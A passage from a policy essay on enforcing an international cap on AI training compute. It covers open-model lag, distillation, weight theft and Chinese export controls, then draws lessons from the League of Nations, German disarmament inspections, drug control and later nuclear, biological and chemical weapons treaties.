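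These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test data are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two of the newest open models, the Chinese GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on.

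If a closed model became dangerous in January, an equally capable open model would be on the internet in May, assuming the average lag of four months. Users can remove an open model's guardrails, and nobody can recall the copies. Before release, this is one of the easier routes to block, because a known company has to decide to publish the weights and can be persuaded not to. Meta's chief executive wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by early 2026 the company seemed to be backing away from them. A rule against releasing certain models would have to bind only a few developers, rather than everyone with the few chips needed to run them.

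Followers can also train on the outputs of a closed model, a form of the distillation described earlier. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that this reduces the compute they need several-fold, but probably not tenfold. They don't need much data either. Developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of its output, and MiniMax, a Chinese company, may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

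Small student models learn less than large ones. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 got 71.5% right, a student with 32 billion parameters got 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion got 33.8%. If distillation saved a factor of five, it would shorten the life of the illustrative cap by about a year and a half at *g* = 3. But distillation only works while outsiders can query the dangerous model, so the owner can prevent it by keeping the model private.

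Keeping a model private does not help if someone steals its weights. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different chips and in saved checkpoints. Barnett adds that the developer might want to hide a copy, and that nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. There is no estimated growth rate for theft as there is for algorithms and chips, partly because victims may never notice it. The risk depends on how many companies hold dangerous weights and how well they guard them. Barnett therefore recommends that governments prevent the training of such models.

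### Small sites and automated researchers

A defector could train its own model across many small sites. At the same assumed rate per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 7,900 chips a full year. Eighty sites with a hundred chips each would be enough if they lost no time communicating, but links between distant sites are far slower than those inside a data centre. Frontier companies and smaller groups both keep publishing training methods that need less communication. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though Barnett thinks a competent adversary might evade the providers. The defector would also have to acquire 7,900 chips without anyone noticing, which is difficult while so few factories make them.

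AI systems that do AI research could speed up several of these trends at once, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has begun. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a more direct sign. Contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, completed a very demanding piece of code on about 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

If AI doubled the pace of research on algorithms, *g* would rise from 3 to 9, and the illustrative cap would last 2.1 years instead of 4.2. But human and AI researchers both need compute for their experiments. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. In its scenario without restraint, progress still accelerates because better AI is also better at research. The first half of the model's capability scale takes about 15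 months, and the second half takes about three.

Automated research would also make limits on AI research harder to enforce. So few people can advance the frontier today that governments would probably notice if a secret project recruited many of them. A project that used AI to do the research would need only chips and a good enough model.

### Export controls as a test

The United States has been trying to keep advanced compute from China since October 2022, when it restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues call this one of two shocks to Chinese developers that year, along with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT the following month.

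The controls seem to have kept Chinese companies short of compute. In 2025 MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for domestic chips is unstable and poorly documented. Zhipu's chief executive has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. It's hard to say how much of this is due to the controls, because American companies were also investing enormous sums.

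Smugglers bring some chips into China despite American export controls, and Chinese companies rent others in data centres abroad. Outsiders do not know how much computing power China gets in these ways, and the American government may not either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials can't see how China uses compute unless they require identity checks like those banks perform on customers.

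The US government also loosened its own export rules. The Commerce Department used to presume that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. On 15 January 2026 it began considering applications case by case, with conditions such as independent testing and checks on remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

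Policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now need licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Before the rule, a data centre in a third country could buy chips that a Chinese company could not, then rent that company remote access to them. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs the controls, says it wants to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on shipments. It is too early to know whether the rule works, but it came four years after the first controls, about as long as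 the illustrative cap would last at *g* = 3.

Chinese laboratories have stayed fairly close despite all this. Since 2023 their best models have trailed the American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. That ranking partly reflects price, and most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

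A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can stay seven months behind only if the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in seven months. That corresponds to a *g* of about 50, which is within MIRI's range for catching up. Distillation and copied methods probably account for much of this drop. So a large advantage in hardware has given the United States a lead of months, and that lead might shrink if American companies stopped advancing and Chinese ones didn't.

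For preventing a catastrophe, how much compute a country has matters more than how far it trails the leader. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the Horinger data centre has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. On paper, that is enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Export controls have limited how many large models China can train and how many customers it can serve, but it can probably still do a single run of that size.

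This doesn't show that a treaty would do equally badly, because the United States imposed the controls on China without its agreement, and China is free to build its own chips. If China joined a treaty, inspectors could visit Horinger, which no export rule allows. The controls are a better guide to how well the world could contain a large state that refused to join.

### The frontier moves too

Better algorithms help both leading AI developers and those behind them. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, in which a given ability becomes affordable to more actors, from a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more ability. In their example, as efficiency improves, a large company is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability, a smaller company can do the same some time later, and eventually an individual can too. By then the large company has a much stronger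 model, particularly if it has also been increasing its budget.

If that is right, a few developers that governments can watch will usually be the first to develop dangerous capabilities. Those developers can use the time before the capabilities spread to prepare, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Proliferation would still make a breach more likely, but each breach would do less damage.

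Judging by the open-weight lag, they would have about four months in general and six or seven in cyber security. That may not be enough. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already repaired the flaws and published the repairs, but had not yet shipped them to users, whose browsers were still vulnerable.

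Pilz and colleagues think attackers may have the advantage in some fields, such as biotechnology, however large the defenders' lead. Some dangerous capabilities may also appear first in smaller models. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a ten-thousandth of Miotti's initial cap. The paper warns that similar biological design tools could help people develop weapons.

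A defensive lead is also hard to maintain during a halt. Pilz and colleagues show that when leaders reach a ceiling on performance, the access effect continues and smaller actors catch up. A cap on training would create such a ceiling for everyone who obeyed it. A defector that secretly exceeded the cap might have a stronger model than anyone trying to stop it. Its opponents would still have far more chips to run the permitted models, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that running more of them could make up for some of the lost lead.

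## The League of Nations and what an oversight body needs

A cap on training works only if somebody checks the data centres and acts when a developer exceeds the cap. Many proposals give this job to an international oversight body. Such a body would probably have no army, so it would have to rely on its members to punish violators. The League of Nations, which existed from 1920 to 1946, relied on its members in the same way.

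### How the League worked

The governments that won the First World War founded the League to prevent another such war. Under its charter, the Covenant, every member had one vote in the Assembly. A smaller Council handled most crises. Great powers had permanent seats on the Council, and the Assembly elected other members to its temporary seats, which grew from four at first to eleven by 1936.

Article 5 of the Covenant required every member present to agree to most decisions in the Assembly or the Council. A majority could settle questions of procedure, including the appointment of a committee of inquiry. Article 15 made another exception for reports on disputes, where the votes of the countries involved did not count. The report could recommend a settlement, but other members had no duty to impose it.

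Article 16 set out the penalties. A member that went to war in breach of the Covenant counted as having attacked all the others, who promised to cut off trade, finance and travel "immediately". For military action, the Council could only recommend what forces each member should send.

Under the Covenant, the economic penalty for a breach was automatic, but nobody was responsible for ruling that a breach had occurred, so each government could judge for itself. In 1921 the Assembly proposed that the Council should give an opinion on whether a breach had occurred, without counting the accused country's vote, and recommend a date for sanctions to begin. The notes in the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* list this amendment as still awaiting ratification when the League dissolved.

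The League also never had all the great powers as members. The American president, Woodrow Wilson, chaired the commission that drafted its Covenant, but the United States never joined. The Senate failed to approve the *Treaty of Versailles* (1919), which contained the Covenant, in November 1919 and again in March 1920. Germany joined in 1926 and gave notice in 1933. Japan and Italy also left. The Soviet Union joined in 1934, and the Council expelled it in December 1939 for attacking Finland, leaving Britain and France as the only great powers in the League. Of the 63 states that ever belonged, 17 withdrew. To withdraw, a member only had to give two years' notice and, in theory, meet its obligations first.

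### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-east China. They blamed Chinese soldiers, and the Japanese army used the incident as a pretext to occupy the region. China appealed to the League. In October, 13 members of the Council voted to call on Japan to withdraw its troops by mid-November. Japan voted against the resolution, which failed because it needed a unanimous vote.

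In December, this time with Japan's consent, the Council appointed a commission of inquiry led by a British peer, the Earl of Lytton. By the time the commission reached Manchuria in the spring of 1932, Japan had set up a puppet state there called Manchukuo. Lytton's report came out in October, with detailed proposals for a settlement.

The Assembly adopted those proposals on 24 February 1933, seventeen months after the explosion, and found against Japan. Only Japan voted no, and its vote did not count because it was a party to the dispute. The Assembly asked members not to recognise Manchukuo and set up a committee to follow events, but it imposed no sanctions. A month later Japan gave notice that it would leave the League, complaining of the Assembly's "gross errors", and it held Manchuria until 1945.

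Japan's veto therefore explains only part of the failure. Once the members had found a procedure that Japan could not block, they still did not want to take on the burden of enforcement. Japan had never declared war, which gave them an excuse not to apply Article 16. The United States and the Soviet Union were better placed than most members to put pressure on Japan, but neither belonged to the League at the time.

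### Abyssinia, 1935 to 1936

The League acted much faster when Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, on 3 October 1935. Four days later the Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and 50 members of the Assembly then agreed. Italy voted against, and Albania, Austria and Hungary abstained. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* describes those three countries as dependent on Italy or ideologically close to it.

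A committee drew up sanctions, which took effect on 18 November. Members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also stopped selling it certain products useful in war, including rubber, tin, aluminium and transport animals, and promised to help each other with the cost of the sanctions.

The list left out oil, which Italy needed for its trucks, ships and aircraft. The usual reason was that the United States and other non-members could replace any oil that members refused to sell. In early November the Committee of Eighteen, which managed the sanctions, agreed in principle to embargo oil and coal if an investigation showed that the embargo would work. What followed was mostly postponement. According to *Oil Sanctions*, a British official dispatch of 25 November, the committee put off its next meeting because the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, was busy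 with a political crisis at home.

The British and French governments did not want an oil embargo either. They feared war with Italy, and France hoped for Italian help against Germany. In December Laval and the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, worked out a peace plan that would have given Italy a large part of Abyssinia. TWL Ethiopia's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* explains that the plan was meant to make an oil sanction unnecessary. Someone leaked it to the French press, and Hoare resigned after a public outcry. *Oil Embargo*, a newspaper report from that month, recounts how the committee still postponed the embargo indefinitely.

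In February 1936 a group of experts reported on Italy's oil needs. The New Zealand Herald's *Oil Sanctions* (1936) judged the prospects "far from promising" unless the United States changed its attitude. On 6 April Hoare's successor, Anthony Eden, was still telling Parliament that the question had to wait for another committee, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May, and the League lifted its sanctions on 15 July.

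Smith argues in *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, using cabinet papers opened in 1967, that Britain reluctantly led the effort to impose sanctions, and that without Britain the League would probably have imposed none.

Stronger sanctions might have failed too. Ristuccia's *1935 sanctions against Italy* examines whether Britain and France could have stopped the war by cutting off coal and oil, without American help or a naval blockade. Census data suggest that Italian industry would have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying coal. Germany's withdrawal from the League had taken effect on 21 October 1935, four weeks before the sanctions began.

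### The disarmament of Germany

The violations in Manchuria and Abyssinia were open. An AI oversight body would also have to find violations that a government was hiding, and the disarmament of Germany after 1919 is a better guide to that problem. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, for the army, navy and air force, checked whether Germany complied. The main victorious powers, not the League, appointed the commissions and received their reports.

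The Allied inspectors who oversaw Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles had unusually broad rights. Under the treaty articles in the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, they could go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked. Germany had to hand over documents, provide labour to destroy the weapons and pay the inspectors' costs, which came to nearly 29 million gold marks.

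*Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, describes how the commissions collected lists of depots and factories, took delivery of surplus arms and watched workers destroy them. The army commission had 337 officers and about 700 other staff for the whole country. By 1924 inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories, and a British general reported that all but a few had complied.

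Inspectors arrived late because the treaty came into force almost seven months after Germany signed it. By then hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed to civilians. German liaison officers sometimes failed to turn up, which gave factory managers an excuse to keep inspectors out. In 1922, crowds in two towns stoned Allied vehicles.

War material was also hard to define. Nitrogen compounds could become fertiliser or gunpowder, and the machinery for making sporting rifles was practically the same as for military ones.

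In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over unpaid reparations. Germany stopped cooperating, and inspections largely ceased for almost two years. When the inspectors returned in September 1924, they made about 800 visits in six weeks and found, among other things, that Germany had revived its banned general staff under another name.

Germany did some of the hidden work abroad. A secret flying school at Lipetsk in Russia trained about 120 German fighter pilots by 1933. The arms manufacturer Krupp set up a dummy company in the Netherlands to design submarines, and shipyards in Finland and Spain later built prototypes. At home, the army told the German cabinet in February 1927 that it had secret stocks of about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces. It had enough ammunition for about one day of battle.

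Burns and Urquidi conclude that the commissions detected every significant violation and that the evasions of the 1920s added little to Germany's military strength. They admit that the first conclusion rests on German records, and that violators may not have written everything down. Still, Germany had no significant tank force, submarines or heavy artillery when inspections ended, so the inspectors seem to have done the main part of their job.

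The air commission closed in 1922, though a smaller committee stayed until 1926. The navy commission closed in 1924 and the army commission on 31 January 1927. After that the League had the right to investigate, but it never sent an inspector to Germany, and no government asked it to. Military attachés and spies took over and, according to Burns and Urquidi, were about as good as the commissions at discovering violations.

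The failure came afterwards. In August 1933, six months after Hitler took power, France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament and asked it to check the evidence. The War Office agreed with about 90% of it, but the Foreign Office delayed replying for months because it hoped to save a disarmament conference in Geneva. The Foreign Office then said its own evidence came from secret sources that it could not offer as proof. In January 1934 it warned that taking the matter to the League would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France apparently gave up. In March 1935 Hitler openly rejected the limits on the army and air force. Three months later Britain signed an agreement with him that replaced the limits on the navy.

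### Counting opium

The League had more success with drugs. The Covenant put it in charge of supervising agreements on opium and other dangerous drugs, and a 1925 convention created the Permanent Central Opium Board to collect statistics. Governments reported how much of each drug their countries made, imported, exported and held in stock. Because the exporting and importing governments both reported a shipment, the Board could compare their figures.

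Under a second convention, which took effect in 1933, each government also estimated the quantity of drugs its country would need for medicine and science in the coming year. A supervisory body reviewed the figures and made its own estimate for any country that sent none. Manufacturers could then make only enough to meet these needs. Suppose a country estimated that it needed 100 kilograms of morphine, but exporters' records showed that it had already bought 130. The Board could notify the other parties, which then had to stop exporting to that country for the rest of the year.

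The United States joined the second convention despite staying out of the League. The system made it much harder for legal factories to supply smugglers. It did less to curb poppy farming and secret laboratories, where much of the illegal trade moved. The United Nations took over the system in 1946, and the one that replaced it still relies on estimates and statistics.

Controlling drugs was easier than preventing war. Only a few countries had large drug factories, and officials could weigh the product. A government that complied lost some revenue, but its safety didn't depend on having more morphine than its neighbours. The penalty also did exporters little harm compared with an oil embargo that might start a war.

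The drug control system could also tolerate some smuggling. A smuggled crate of heroin did serious harm, but officials could try to stop the next one. Dynomight's standard for unsafe AI is that nobody ever builds it anywhere, and drug control failed to meet that kind of standard every day.

For AI, this method suits chips better than models. There are so few chip factories that an oversight body could compare their sales with what data centres report. It couldn't do the same for a stolen copy of a model's weights, because no one's accounts would show it.

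### What an AI oversight body would need

The League's oil embargo against Italy stalled largely because the United States was not a member. An AI oversight body would need every major power, including at least the United States and China, along with the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. If a supplier stayed out, it could sell to a country that broke the rules, as American companies could have sold oil to Italy. Membership alone would not be enough, since Japan and Italy were both League members when they attacked. The body would also need rules that delayed and penalized withdrawal, perhaps by cutting off chip exports to any country that left.

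An oversight body needs to make decisions that no violator can veto. Japan's single vote defeated the League Council's resolution in October 1931. Some League procedures could exclude a country from voting on its own case, but its friends could still protect it. During the drafting of the Covenant, Tasker Bliss, an American general, warned Wilson that one small power might be able to veto disarmament. An AI oversight body might let a large majority, not counting the accused country, order an inspection or a temporary stop. The great powers would find this hard to accept, because any of them might one day be accused.

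**Inspectors and technical staff.** In 1919 the French delegate Léon Bourgeois asked for a way to verify how many arms each country produced. Wilson refused, saying that "no nation will consent to control", and the Covenant only required members to exchange information. The League therefore had no permanent inspectors, and Lytton's commission took months to assemble and reach Manchuria. An AI body would need inspectors who were ready to travel at once and had the technical knowledge to interpret what they found, because the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, just as the same machines could make permitted or forbidden rifles.

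**Access to intelligence.** National spies will sometimes learn of a secret project before any inspector does. But tips are not enough, as Britain's refusal to reveal its sources in 1933 shows. Burns and Urquidi point out that once the commissions had gone, no agency could produce proof publicly and officially. An oversight body could use a confidential tip to choose which site to inspect, then publish what its own inspectors found. It would also need good analysts. In 1936 French officials underestimated how much stronger their army was than Germany's, partly because they had counted Nazi paramilitaries as trained soldiers.

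An oversight body needs sanctions that its members have agreed in advance. Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, members were committed to a complete break in trade, but when Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 they still had to choose which goods to stop selling, and they argued over oil until Ethiopia had lost the war. The drug convention was more specific about when to act. If a country exceeded its estimate, exports to it would stop. An AI treaty could list the chips, spare parts and remote computing services that members would withhold after a given breach. It should also settle who compensates countries that lose business, since those countries would have the strongest reason to delay.

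**An oversight body needs a way to stop a project quickly.** The League's sanctions against Italy began 46 days after the invasion, which was fast for diplomacy. A hundred thousand chips could finish a frontier training run in about a month, so a body that moved as fast as the League did in its best case could be too late. It would need the power to order a pause before hearing the dispute, and someone able to carry out the order, such as the host government or the company that supplies the computing power.

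An oversight body needs rules that can be updated. An amendment to the Covenant needed ratification by every member of the Council and a majority of the Assembly, and some amendments adopted in 1921 took effect only in 1924. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years, so a compute cap that took that long to revise would be badly out of date. Drug control had a similar problem when chemists invented synthetic opiates that the existing conventions did not cover. A 1948 protocol extended control to any drug with similar harmful effects. An AI treaty could likewise refer to dangerous capabilities as well as FLOP, and let technical staff lower the cap without another ratification.

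An oversight body needs secure funding. League members paid its expenses, and five of them were behind on their payments when they left. Losing a large member was worse. Under a scale that the Assembly drafted in 1921, Japan and Italy together would have paid about 13% of the total. The commissions in Germany were less exposed to this problem because the defeated country had to pay for them. No major power will accept such terms today, so an AI body might do better with a fee on advanced chips, which a single government could not easily withhold.

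**Legitimacy.** By the early 1930s many people in Britain thought the Treaty of Versailles had been too harsh. The British military attaché in Berlin wrote that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions". Germany also complained, with some justice, that the victors had not reduced their own armaments as they had promised. This made Britain less willing to punish German violations even when it had good evidence. An AI protocol that let today's leaders keep training while everyone else stopped might be hard to enforce for the same reason. The drug conventions had less trouble with this, partly because they applied the same system to every country.

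### Where the comparison fails

Enforcement is easier for AI in some ways. Italy could buy oil and coal from many sellers, while a defector would have few places to buy advanced chips. Many of the relevant actors are companies, which a government can raid or close without asking an international body. The League's experience is most relevant when a government supports or runs the forbidden project.

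In other ways AI is harder to oversee. Nobody could hide the occupation of Manchuria, and even under Hitler the German army needed more than 18 months to reach 300,000 men. A data centre is easier to hide than an invading army, and a copied model could spread in hours. The League also survived several failures before the Second World War, whereas an AI body might not get a second chance if one unsafe system can cause a global catastrophe.

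The League was also unusually unlucky. It faced the Great Depression and several aggressive dictatorships within its first 15 years, so its collapse doesn't prove that all such bodies must fail.

The biggest difference may be in what violators expect to gain. Japan wanted Manchuria and got it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who expect superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. That is plausible for leaders who are convinced of the danger. But in 1933 Britain and France largely agreed about the facts of German rearmament and still disagreed about how dangerous it was to confront Germany. A government that thinks its own researchers can build superintelligence safely would expect to gain from breaking the ban, much as Japan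 expected to gain from taking Manchuria.

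## What earlier treaties on dangerous technology achieved

The League tried to prevent war in general. After 1945, governments also negotiated agreements about particular technologies, some of which worked much better. The agreements differed in how many actors had to comply, how easily others could detect a breach, and what a party could gain by cheating.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was the country most likely to build them next. A deal between those two governments might have prevented the arms race that followed.

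The American plan grew out of a report by advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who did not think inspections alone could control nuclear technology. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the advisers wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and do all the work that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no single country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

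In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a tougher version of the advisers' plan. The advisers had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment that no Security Council member could veto. This would have fixed one of the League's main weaknesses, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that it mattered much, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

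The order of the steps was a bigger problem. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and discuss how to check compliance afterwards.

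Ten countries voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and the general who had run the American bomb project compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. Even with goodwill, any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack by revealing where its nuclear plants were.

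### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In a 1960 campaign debate, John F. Kennedy said there were signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). By March 1963 he thought there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). China became the fifth nuclear power in October 1964. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today.

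The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, deserves some of the credit. The five countries that already had the bomb could keep it, but promised to work towards disarmament. All other members promised not to build one, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these members do not divert material to weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

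Countries also had reasons for restraint besides the treaty. Many relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and both superpowers pressed their allies not to build their own. Making the material for a bomb also takes large plants and rare equipment, much as training a frontier model takes a large data centre. Kennedy's forecasts may also have been too high. Still, more than 30 countries started or considered a weapons programme, and most of them gave it up, including South Africa, which built seven nuclear devices and then dismantled them.

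### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the treaty and let the IAEA regularly inspect its declared nuclear sites. A British minister told Parliament in November 1991 that these inspections had found no significant diversion of material (Hansard, 1991). Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret programme at sites it had not declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered how large the programme was. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) estimates that it involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and judges that one of its factories could have given Iraq enough material for a bomb within 18 to 30 months.

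The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model for stricter agreements, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Signing one is voluntary, and 137 states had one in force by 2024. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded for only 75 of the 137 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For almost all the others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

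In theory the IAEA could already demand a "special inspection" of a suspicious site. Robert Kelley, who took part in the weapons inspections in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, says in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the agency has in practice forfeited this right by hardly ever using it. Demanding access to a country's secret site can start a major crisis, so the agency prefers informal visits that both sides can call voluntary.

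Kelley also describes how much inspectors' work depends on the host government. In South Africa, which wanted to prove that it had disarmed, a few people could check the weapons programme, although the government had already destroyed most of the records. Inspecting Iraq in the 1990s required a huge, almost military operation. By 2003 Iraq was cooperating and the IAEA could document that no nuclear programme remained, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. A government that expects punishment whatever the inspectors find has less reason to let them in.

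### North Korea's withdrawal

In North Korea the inspectors did catch the breach early. They began work in 1992 and soon found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match the waste from producing it. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency then asked to see two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, one of the very few it has attempted. North Korea refused again and announced that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended that decision in June.

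Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium reactors in exchange for help building two civilian reactors. IAEA staff monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. That December North Korea broke the agency's seals and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council expressed concern but imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, 14 years after inspectors found the first discrepancy.

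As of 2010, North Korea was the only country that had announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). Its withdrawal showed how little the other members could do when a country left. SIPRI estimates that North Korea now has about 60 warheads.

Force has not clearly worked better. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged sites since. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported in November that the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium. The bombing may have set the programme back, but the rest of the world now knows less about it.

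The treaty is also losing support. Its last three review conferences ended without an agreed document, the most recent in May 2026. SIPRI's director blames the nuclear states, which are modernising their weapons instead of moving towards disarmament as they promised.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

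The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments suspected otherwise but could not prove it. Better evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

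A biological weapons laboratory looks much like one that makes vaccines, and its product fits in a freezer. Soviet leaders, who were cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention, seem to have suspected that the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because his advisers thought they were of little military use. Negotiators later spent years on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose company secrets.

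### Destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have since watched its members destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile on 7 July 2023, after more than 30 years of work. OPCW (2023) confirmed that every stockpile members had declared was then gone. This was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

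This applies only to declared weapons. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported at the time that some states probably still have secret reserves. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Governments seem to share the reluctance that Kelley describes at the IAEA.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens more people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigation. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty unlikely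 to deter a government fighting a civil war. The convention probably saved lives in Syria by removing so many chemical weapons, but it could not stop the government from using sarin again while it was fighting for survival and had Russia's protection.

### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every country has joined the protocol.

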